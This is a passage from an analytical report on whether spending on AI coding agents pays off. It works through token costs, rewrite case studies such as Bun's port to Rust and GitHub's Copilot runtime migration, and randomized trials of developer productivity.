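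However, a lower cost per token does not necessarily mean a lower cost per task. An agent that re-reads a long conversation twice as often processes more cached text. Cached text is the cheapest kind, so the agent's average price per token falls while its bill rises. Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before.

Many firms are also moving simple work to cheaper models. 张 reports growing demand for "model routers", which send easy tasks to inexpensive models, and for "gateways" with which companies monitor and limit their staff's use. The saving depends on how often the cheap model fails. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure takes human time worth *h* to sort out, the expected cost of a finished task is

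(*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*)/*p*

Suppose each failure wastes ten minutes of a developer's time, worth about $17. Including that wasted time, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten finishes a task for about $3 on average. One that costs ten cents per attempt and succeeds six times in ten finishes it for about $11. PitchBook (2026), an investor data provider, reached a similar result for a representative office task carried out by an agent. Including the human time lost to failures, the task cost about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most expensive models it compared, and about $5.83 with the cheapest. The cheaper model still costs less on simple tasks, where both nearly always succeed.

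This calculation also counts against sceptics who would save money just by forcing everyone onto the cheapest model. A developer's time is so expensive that avoiding a few failures can pay for a lot of tokens.

### Why the total can still rise

A firm's bill is the number of users, times the tasks each user gives the agents, times the cost per task. If the cost per task falls by 40 percent, the bill still rises when the total number of tasks grows by more than two-thirds. Uber quadrupled its users, so it would have needed to cut the cost per user by 75 percent to keep its bill flat.

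Economists call the general pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain was burning more coal even though steam engines needed less of it. Spending rises when consumption grows by a larger factor than the price falls, and AI has so far followed that pattern. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain which found that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 percent. At half the price, five and a half times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much. Ramp's more recent figures show a smaller increase. Among customers who track their tokens with its software, volume rose 37 percent between late September and late October and spending rose 9 percent, which implies that the average price per token fell by about a fifth. PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026) relays Ramp's announcement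 that its customers' spending on tokens had multiplied 20.7 times since June 2025, though some of that growth will have come from firms buying tokens for the first time.

A rising bill is not wasteful if each added task is worth more than the tokens it uses. But the tasks a firm takes on only after the price falls are ones it did not think were worth the old price. Cohen is right that a firm can recover from a quarter of overspending if it can recognise overspending when it happens. Macdonald's complaint was that Uber could not yet tell whether it was overspending.

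Caps stop total spending from rising, but they restrict useful token use as well as waste. Under Uber's rule, an engineer like Bosworth's best would hit the same limit as a colleague running agents to win a leaderboard. 张 adds that limits can reduce the productivity gains that justified the spending, and reports that the software company Databricks sets no limit on its engineers' AI budgets.

The consulting firm Accenture has tried something between the two. According to a leaked memo described in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude per person per month, and anything above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Some staff had been spending as much as $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had put a firm limit on access and said that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach. Under such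 a scheme, heavy users can continue if someone with a budget agrees that the extra use is worth paying for.

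## The case that the gains are no longer small

Suppose a developer with a loaded cost of $200,000 a year uses $5,000 of tokens in one month. Spending at that rate all year would require a 30 percent productivity gain to break even. If her agent finishes a project that month that would have taken her three months by hand, her employer gets $50,000 of work for about $22,000, including her own time.

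People who think the gains are no longer small argue that "a few percent" describes the autocomplete era, when AI helped developers type code they had already planned. Since late 2025, they say, agents have done whole tasks, so a firm should compare its spending with the cost of the work done rather than with a fraction of a salary.

AI labs and their investors believe the gains are no longer small, a view that would justify their revenue. OpenAI, for instance, says single runs of its Codex agent often last more than six hours, many of them while staff are asleep. But many engineers with no models to sell agree. In *It's Over*, Morgan (2026), an independent app developer, accepts that writing code by hand is finished and dates his own realisation to the summer of 2025. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, but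 by late January he was describing a phase shift.

### Bun in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used AI agents to port its 535,496 lines of Zig code to Rust, another programming language, in 11 days. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and Bun's developers were constantly fixing the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

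*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to port Bun from Zig. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once. They overwrote one another's work at first, so Sumner changed their instructions. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms.

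The work used 78.6 billion tokens, about as many as 29,000 repairs of the Ansible bug, and would have cost a customer around $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which at $200,000 each comes to $600,000. The token count covers only the work up to the merge, so it leaves out the 11 rounds of security review that followed and the repair of 19 faults the port introduced. Even if that later work doubled the token use, the total would be about $330,000.

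Sumner wrote that recent versions of Claude Code run on the port, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in the copy on his computer. However, Sumner made the port with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so most firms could not have bought the same result in May.

### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

GitHub has reported a larger saving. Copilot's agent depends on a runtime, the software that manages its sessions and tools and sends its requests to the model. Toub (2026), an engineer at Microsoft, describes moving the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The migration took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team replaced one component at a time through 128 pull requests while continuing to release new versions.

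By Toub's own accounting, the job took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his time (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). He estimated that before agents it would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two" (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

Toub's estimate does not specify the size of the team. Eight engineers working for 18 months at $200,000 a year would cost

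8 × 1.5 × $200,000 = $2.4 million

The tokens cost 5 percent of that, but people also worked on the AI route. Toub's three weeks come to $12,000 at the same rate, though an engineer of his seniority surely costs more. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says that GitHub's "one engineer" headline is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the code that connects the runtime to other programs. If each of the 128 pull requests took a colleague one day, that would add $102,400 and bring the AI route to $234,400, about a tenth of the cost by hand.

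Nobody did the same rewrite by hand, so the $2.4 million can't be checked directly. Bun's port to Rust is a rough comparison. The new code is about 780,000 lines, nearly as many as GitHub's, but Sumner allowed three engineer-years for the port, while the calculation above allows 12 for GitHub's rewrite. Bun's code was translated mechanically and all at once, which should be quicker by hand than replacing a program piece by piece while others keep changing it. Despite that difference, the table includes a row for GitHub at Sumner's pace. The Bun row allows a month of Sumner's own time.

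| Project and assumed team by hand | Tokens | People's time with agents | Total with agents | Cost by hand | Cost by hand as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, eight engineers for 18 months | $120,000 | $114,400 | $234,400 | $2,400,000 | 10 |
| GitHub, three engineers for a year | $120,000 | $114,400 | $234,400 | $600,000 | 2.6 |
| Bun, three engineers for a year | $165,000 | $16,700 | $181,700 | $600,000 | 3.3 |

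Even in the least favourable row, agents cut the cost by about 60 percent. The estimates would have to be far off for the true saving to be only a few percent.

### Projects that nobody would have paid for

A firm saves $2.4 million only if it would otherwise have spent $2.4 million. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. Toub likewise says that agents made a whole category of projects feasible.

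Let *V* be what the finished project is worth to the firm, *W* its cost by hand and *A* its cost with agents. The firm's gain is

min(*V*, *W*) − *A*

If the project is worth more than it would cost by hand, the firm would have done it anyway, so it saves *W* − *A*. Otherwise the firm gains only *V* − *A*. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, GitHub gained nearly $2.2 million if the new runtime is worth at least $2.4 million, but only about $266,000 if it is worth $500,000. If the runtime is worth less than $234,400, GitHub lost money.

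Neither company has published a value for *V*. Sumner reports that the new Bun fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5 percent faster. Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux with it, but "barely anyone noticed". Jovanović relays benchmarks in which GitHub's new runtime ran three to six times faster, and faster still when built into another program. These are real improvements, though customers may not pay more for them.

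Supporters reply that low-value tasks matter because firms have so many of them waiting. Engineer's Codex argues that every engineering team has a backlog of migrations and small annoyances, none worth a week of an engineer's time. If an engineer can now clear 10 or 20 of them in a week, together they may be worth doing. This gain is plausible, and a measure of time saved on existing tasks would miss it. But valuing the backlog at what it would cost to do by hand overstates the gain, because firms do their most valuable work first. The publication's author also works on a widely used AI agent.

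### An old program to copy

Both rewrites had an advantage that most programming lacks, because they started from an existing program. Engineer's Codex explains that this program acts as a specification, and engineers can check the new version against it. New software is harder because people often find out what they want only by trying it.

The developer of the Ladybird web browser used AI coding tools to move about 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. He thought the work would have taken him several months by hand. He required the old and new versions to produce output that matched byte for byte. Willison (2026), who quotes his account, argues that good tests and a trusted program to compare against make this kind of work much less risky.

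Google's sixfold speedup came on a code migration, which is similar work. If it cut the engineers' hours to a sixth, Google could spend up to five times the remaining wage bill on tokens before the saving was gone. For example, if a migration needed $200,000 of engineers' time instead of $1.2 million, Google would break even by spending $1 million on tokens.

Some people doubt that such results will carry over to other companies' old systems. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of one million lines of code per engineer per month, as part of a plan to replace its C and C++ code by 2030. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun has since beaten Microsoft's target rate, at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, but it did so for only 11 days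 and had a thorough set of tests.

Many companies don't have such tests. Osmani (2026) writes in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that in old systems the code no longer fully describes how the software behaves. Some rules exist only in colleagues' memories or in what other teams have come to rely on. An agent working unsupervised on such a system may produce something that appears to work but has the wrong design. The firm would pay for the mistake later, as part of *R*, the cost of extra review and repair.

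### One engineer in place of four

A case study from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, comes closer to ordinary company work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) follows a single engineer who built a platform for digital signatures. The engineer had no old version to copy, and the new code had to fit the bank's existing systems and its regulators' rules. The bank had planned the project for four people over six three-week sprints. The engineer delivered it in three sprints.

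One agent turned the business requirements into features, and another wrote detailed specifications from them. The engineer checked both, then supervised a coding agent on parts that needed judgement, such as business rules, and let another work alone on routine parts, such as connections between systems. The engineer accepted 90 percent of the generated code without structural changes. All 113 integration tests, which check that the parts work together, passed, and final validation found one defect.

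The engineer needed nine weeks for what had been planned as 72 weeks of work. That cut direct staffing cost by more than 85 percent, though the figure omits the price of the AI tools and the time of the specialists who signed off on each feature. Even if the engineers cost only $50,000 a year each, the 63 weeks saved would be worth about $63,000, while two tools at Uber's cap would cost roughly $6,000 over nine weeks.

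However, the bank compared the result with a plan and with the team's record on earlier projects. No other team built the same platform without AI, and plans can overestimate the time needed. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's technology. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the agents multiplied existing expertise rather than replacing it, so a firm can't assume that its average developer would do as well. They also found that a typical piece of work still took 15 to 20 days, because it had to wait for approvals and handovers.

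The project ran in August and September 2025, before the improvement in the tools that supporters date to the end of that year. Vilas Boas and colleagues therefore regard the figures as a lower bound on what the same arrangement could achieve now. They may be right about the tools, but the project had only one engineer, so its results cannot show what a typical team would gain.

### How many attempts fail

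All five projects succeeded. Companies have little reason to publicise a rewrite they abandoned after spending $100,000 on tokens, and three of the five accounts come from Anthropic, GitHub and Google, which sell coding tools. The successes prove that agents can do such work, but not how often they succeed at it.

How much that matters depends on what the project is worth. Suppose each attempt costs $234,400, as in the GitHub example, and a failed attempt produces nothing useful. If a finished project is worth $2.4 million, the firm breaks even when one attempt in ten succeeds. If it is worth $500,000, nearly half must succeed. A trial run like Sumner's, on three files, improves the odds of breaking even because the firm can stop before spending most of the money.

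### What 349 workers reported

Surveys avoid the problem of hand-picked projects by asking about people's work as a whole. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their work and how much more value they created with it. Of these, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, and the rest were mostly researchers, founders and managers.

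The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but put the gain in value at only 1.4 to 2 times, according to Angels Den, a site for start-up investors. METR says the two can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that she would never have made by hand. If the display takes one hour instead of ten, she has built it ten times as fast. But if it is as useful to her as two hours of her normal work, the value of that hour has only doubled. The gap between *V* and *W* in the rewrites is the same effect on a larger scale.

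Value is therefore the better figure to compare with a token bill. For a developer with a loaded cost of $200,000, a value gain of 1.4 times is worth $80,000 a year. That is more than four times an $18,000 token bill and nearly enough to cover a $90,000 one. If that holds for developers generally, the gains now exceed all but the largest bills.

The sample warrants caution. Only a quarter of the respondents were software engineers. Angels Den adds that METR received replies from about 2 percent of the people it emailed and paid about 70 percent of the participants. People who find AI useful may be more willing to answer a long survey about it.

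Respondents may also misjudge their own gains. If they overstated the low figure fourfold, the real gain would be 10 percent, just enough to cover the $18,000 bill. They could even have mistaken a slowdown for a speedup, as experienced developers did in METR's first experiment, where AI slowed them by 20 percent (METR, 2026).

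## What experiments have measured

Developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, so the firmest evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign the tool to developers or tasks by chance. Any difference between the groups then comes from the tool or from luck, and researchers can estimate how large a difference luck could produce. They usually report a confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the tool may have made no difference.

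### Trials of autocomplete

The oldest of these trials produced the largest gain. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished in 55.8 percent less time, a rate of more than twice as much work per hour. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the tool.

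The sample differed greatly from a corporate software team. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programmers came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and that about half earned less than $10,000 a year. A study at ANZ Bank, cited in *Dear Diary* (2024), also reported a large gain. Programmers who had Copilot were on average 42 percent more productive on programming tasks.

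Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer tested Copilot on their developers' normal work between September 2022 and December 2023. Each gave it to randomly chosen developers or teams before the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and estimated that those who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests a week.

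The separate results are much less certain. The estimated gain was 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of 2 to 53 percent, −19 to 55 percent and −30 to 138 percent respectively, so only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. The pooled gain, which has an interval of 6 to 46 percent, gives more weight to the more precise trials, and Microsoft's trial has about 64 percent of the weight. The manufacturer had the most developers, but its trial has only 6 percent of the weight because all its teams had Copilot within about six weeks, which left little time to compare teams with and without it.

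Part of the uncertainty comes from counting pull requests. The average Microsoft developer completed fewer than one a week, and developers there completed none in 63 percent of the weeks recorded. At Accenture the figure was 87 percent. A few busy or idle weeks can therefore change the average a lot.

Many of the developers who received access to Copilot also ignored it. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5 percent. To estimate the effect on people who used the tool, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If an offer of Copilot raises a group's average output by 4 percent and 40 percent of the group take it up, the gain among users is 4/0.4, or 10 percent. The division also magnifies any difference in output that is due to chance.

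If a firm buys a seat for every developer, its return depends on the smaller of these two gains, the average across the whole group. Cui and colleagues point out that the larger gain, among users, may be more relevant to a firm that pays only for use.

Two other results weaken confidence in the 26 percent estimate. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after a layoff affected 42 percent of the participants. The remaining data suggested a 39 percent fall in pull requests, but the margin of error was wide enough that a gain was also possible. Including that trial lowers the pooled gain to 21 percent. Cui and colleagues also compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not, without relying only on the random assignment, and found a pooled gain of 6 percent. They consider the randomized estimate more credible because people who adopt a tool early may differ from those who don't.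 But a firm that studies its own developers can usually only compare adopters with non-adopters, which can overstate or understate the gain. At Accenture, this comparison gave a gain of 53 percent, while the randomized estimate was 18 percent.

The effect on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10 percent more of the code they saw. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17 percent, perhaps because developers accepted suggestions and ran the code to see whether it worked. At Microsoft, newer and more junior staff adopted Copilot more readily and gained more from it.

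Paradis and colleagues at Google ran a trial with 96 of the company's engineers in the summer of 2024. They asked each engineer to add a service that records messages from a fictional product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. All the engineers received training on three AI features, but only a randomly chosen group could use them. One feature completed code, another adjusted pasted code to fit its new place, and the third wrote code from a plain-English request.

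The engineers with AI took about 21 percent less time, after adjusting for differences such as seniority and hours spent coding. Paradis and colleagues warn that the estimate has a wide confidence interval. Engineers who coded for more hours a day seemed to gain more from AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Google's 21 percent and the 26 percent from the Copilot trials would be worth very different sums to an employer, even though 26 percent more output in the same hours is 21 percent less time per unit. For the $200,000 developer who spends a third of her hours on coding, a 21 percent cut in coding time is worth $14,000 a year. A 26 percent rise in everything she finishes would be worth up to $52,000, but the Copilot result is probably worth less than that because pull requests do not capture all of her work.

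### Slower with AI

Tasks that researchers invent may suit AI better than ordinary work does, and counts of pull requests can rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR designed its 2025 trial to avoid both problems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who worked regularly on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers averaged five years' experience with their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

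Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests from the project, none meant to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in chat and an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens as they worked, sent the finished code for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported their total time.

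A coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task, so each of the 16 developers worked both with and without it, and differences in skill between them mattered much less. The trial covered 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

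The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside specialists' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. By the developers' estimate, a task that took an hour by hand took 48 minutes with AI, but it actually took 71 minutes, or 19 percent longer. At a loaded cost of $100 an hour, an employer relying on that estimate would have recorded a $20 saving on a task that cost $19 more with AI.

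The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but misjudged how AI would affect the time a task took.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, they spent less of it writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

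The researchers considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they were slowed more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the model had no written record of much of what mattered about them. The model's output was unreliable. The developers were also too optimistic about AI, so they presumably kept using it where it didn't help. The sample was too small to test these explanations separately with any confidence.

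Inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues also checked whether cheating, dropped tasks or the way they measured time could explain the result, and found that none did.

They were less sure whether the developers had traded speed for ease. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. That could help explain why they felt faster. Easier work has some value to an employer, because tired or bored people leave, but it does not save any working hours to offset the cost of tokens.

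Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to all programming. They think AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Google's trial fits that view, because its engineers were working on code they had never seen. Many corporate developers are more like those in METR's 2025 trial, who had maintained the same large system for years. That trial gave them serious reason for concern, although the models it tested are now long out of date.

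### Developers who would not work without AI

METR repeated the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many of them working on smaller and younger projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower) and the new ones 4 percent faster (15 percent faster to 9 percent slower).

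Taken at face value, a 4 percent cut in the $200,000 developer's coding time is worth about $2,700 a year, and an 18 percent cut is worth $12,000. Either saving would cover the price of a seat, but not token charges of $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year.

METR called the data unreliable and the figures a likely lower bound on the true speedup, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Random assignment could not correct for this, because developers had already decided whether to take part and which tasks to submit.

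Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10 percent on six of them and by 75 percent on the other four. If she did all ten with AI, she would need 12.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 36 percent. But if a coin flip decides whether she can use AI on each task she submits to the study, she may have to do some by hand. She doesn't want to risk that with the four tasks AI speeds up most, so she submits only the other six. Even with a fair coin, the researchers will measure a saving of about 10 percent.

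Suppose AI halves the time a colleague needs for every task, and he refuses to join a trial that would make him do half his work without it. Because his tasks never enter the data, the measured saving is still 10 percent, although the true saving for the two of them is 43 percent.

In METR's trial, between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged other developers from taking part.

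Bias also entered after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the remaining work done by hand looks quicker than it should. Agents also made the time measurements unreliable. A developer may work on another task while an agent runs, and then has to decide how much of that time to count toward each. If she counts all of it toward both, AI looks slower than it was.

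METR thinks these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimate can be. But the missing developers are probably the most active users of agents, and so the ones with the largest bills.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger who writes as TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias. Using METR's released data, TFD found a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. The developer who gained most had a speedup of 25 percent. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones had gains near the top of what the data showed, which gave an estimated speedup of about 20 percent.

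TFD describes this as a rough exercise that leans towards high speedups, since nobody has data on the missing work. The assumption that half of everything is missing is generous, because METR thinks the problem affected a minority. But the exercise also assumes that AI helped with the missing tasks only about as much as with the best of the recorded ones, and the developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks expected to save 90 percent of the time on them. So 20 percent is not an upper limit.

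Each remedy METR proposes involves a compromise. It could give every developer the same fixed task, as Peng and colleagues did, but that would be less realistic than studying developers' own work. It could make each participant use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent people from withholding tasks but give keen AI users even more reason not to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to accept random assignment.

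METR (2026) also estimated the gain without a control group. It had a language model read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from January, by seven of its technical staff, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent suggested that the tasks went 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. The researcher who did the analysis called the result a soft upper bound and thought the true gain was substantially lower. The sessions cover only work that the staff chose to do with Claude Code, some of which they might never have done by hand.

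### Trials of agents in 2026

The largest trial of current tools took place in August 2026 and has no published results yet. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a Stanford team's plan to test AI with employees of a large Indian IT services firm. The team randomly assigned 6,806 people, of whom it expected about 5,000 to attend, to work without AI, with Copilot using Claude Haiku (Anthropic's smallest model), or with Copilot using Haiku and the larger Sonnet and Opus models. Each person had two sessions of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks per session.

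Participants with AI had $100 of credits per session, enough for roughly a hundred repairs like the Ansible one, so they should have been able to use agents freely. That makes the experiment a test of the kind of spending that worries firms. The tasks came as formal specifications in one session, while in the other, participants had to work out the requirements from an interview with someone with no technical background, which is closer to much of real development.

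The score is the share of test points earned, so a gain will not translate directly into hours saved. The team removed every task that its strongest model could solve from the written specification on its first attempt. This excludes the work on which AI saves the most labour, so the measured gain may understate what a firm would get on a normal mix of tasks. The team didn't run a group without AI for staff who don't normally code. It assumes they would score zero without AI, so any gain for them will depend on that assumption.

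Other studies of agents address different questions. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarises a study in which 20 experienced Copilot users solved tasks with both Copilot and the agent OpenHands, in random order. Because the study compares two AI tools, it cannot show how much faster either is than working by hand. Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, registered an experiment in which participants design web games with a coding agent and sell them to one another, but they are not professional developers at work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent, but it tracks developers' output without randomly assigning the tools. It notes that earlier studies of real work mostly covered assistants built into code editors.

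### Why the results don't add up to one number

Averaging the trials would be misleading, because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI assistants and developers, and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical paper used five. Researchers measured time most often, but they did so with clocks, questionnaires and interviews, on whole tasks and parts of tasks. Even similar measures can conflict. One study reported that pull requests took longer to merge, but that more of them merged on time.

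The studies varied as much in their participants and tasks as in their measures. Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors, such as experience and task difficulty, that researchers thought might have changed their results. Nearly half came from METR's 2025 trial, and 38 appeared in only one paper. Junior developers generally gained more, while findings for senior developers ranged from gains to slowdowns.

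*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) put the results of 23 studies on a common scale and estimated that AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Effects varied substantially between settings. The standard deviation measures how much results differ from one developer or week to another. At Microsoft before the Copilot trial, it was 1.49 pull requests a week, against an average of 0.86, so a gain of 0.33 standard deviations would be 57 percent more pull requests. On a task where the standard deviation was 40 percent of the average time, the same effect would save 13 percent of the time. A firm would have to know the standard deviation for its own work before it could calculate a break-even gain.

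Results also vary with the method researchers use. Wittig and colleagues sorted 167 results by direction. Of those based on developers' perceptions, 71 percent were positive and 7 percent negative, compared with 55 percent and 14 percent of those based on objective measures. The gap was wider between results described only as tendencies, 81 percent of which were positive, and results tested statistically, 54 percent of which were positive.

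Some of this gap comes from the wording of surveys. If a survey asks developers whether a tool has improved their productivity, a "no" could mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, and researchers may record both as neutral. Such a survey could not detect a slowdown like the one METR measured. Perceptions may also differ from measurements because developers who feel more productive may be thinking of effort or enjoyment as well as time. In METR's survey of technical workers, its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong earlier estimates had been.

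The review counts how many results point each way, so it can't show how large the gains were. One paper often contributed several results, and Wittig and colleagues treat the statistical comparison as exploratory. Still, a firm that asks its developers whether a tool helps should expect a more favourable result than if it timed their work.

### Which tools the trials cover

The table lists the trials by the tools they tested. The ranges are confidence intervals.

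| Study | Tools | Developers | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 95 programmers recruited from a freelance marketplace | 55.8% less time on one small task |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | 1,746, mostly in the United States | 27% more pull requests (2% to 53%) |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | Copilot autocomplete, 2023 | 320 in Southeast Asia | 18% more pull requests (−19% to 55%) |
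| Cui and colleagues, manufacturer | Copilot autocomplete, 2023 | 3,054 | 54% more pull requests (−30% to 138%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal completion and editing features, 2024 | 96 Google engineers new to the code | About 21% less time (wide interval) |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers on their own projects | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
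| METR, returning developers | Any tool, including agents, late 2025 | 10 from the 2025 trial | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new developers | Any tool, including agents, late 2025 | 47 on more varied open-source projects | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| AEA RCT Registry | Copilot with Claude models, August 2026 | About 5,000 expected, at an Indian IT services firm | No results yet |

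None of the results in the table covers a model released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, which firms now pay to use. The Stanford trial will test some of this year's tools, but in single sessions of a few hours, on code new to the participants. None of the trials tests an agent that runs overnight, or one developer supervising dozens of agents as Sumner did with Bun. The closest evidence is METR's follow-up, which its researchers consider unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

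## Whether faster coding becomes a gain for the firm

Most of the trials timed developers on coding tasks, but a firm earns money only when customers get software they want. That also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. AI may speed up this other work much less than coding, or even slow it down, so the firm's gain is usually smaller than the speedup in coding.

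### The bottleneck sum

Suppose coding takes a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes

1 − *f* + *f*/*k*

of its former time, and output rises to one divided by that number. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law. If coding is 30 percent of the work and becomes twice as fast, total time falls 15 percent and output rises about 18 percent. If coding took no time at all, output would rise only about 43 percent, because people would still have to do the other 70 percent.

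Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, estimated how much of eight technical jobs consists of coding. They collected the descriptions that people at large firms wrote on LinkedIn of jobs they began between 2018 and 2022. They then used a Claude model to score how much of each description concerned writing, testing, documenting, explaining or debugging code. The table applies the formula to five of the eight jobs.

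| Job | Coding share | Rise in output if coding is twice as fast | Rise in output if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 47% | 31% | 89% |
| Application developer | 36% | 22% | 56% |
| Data engineer | 33% | 20% | 49% |
| Quality-assurance engineer | 22% | 12% | 28% |
| Systems engineer | 7% | 4% | 8% |

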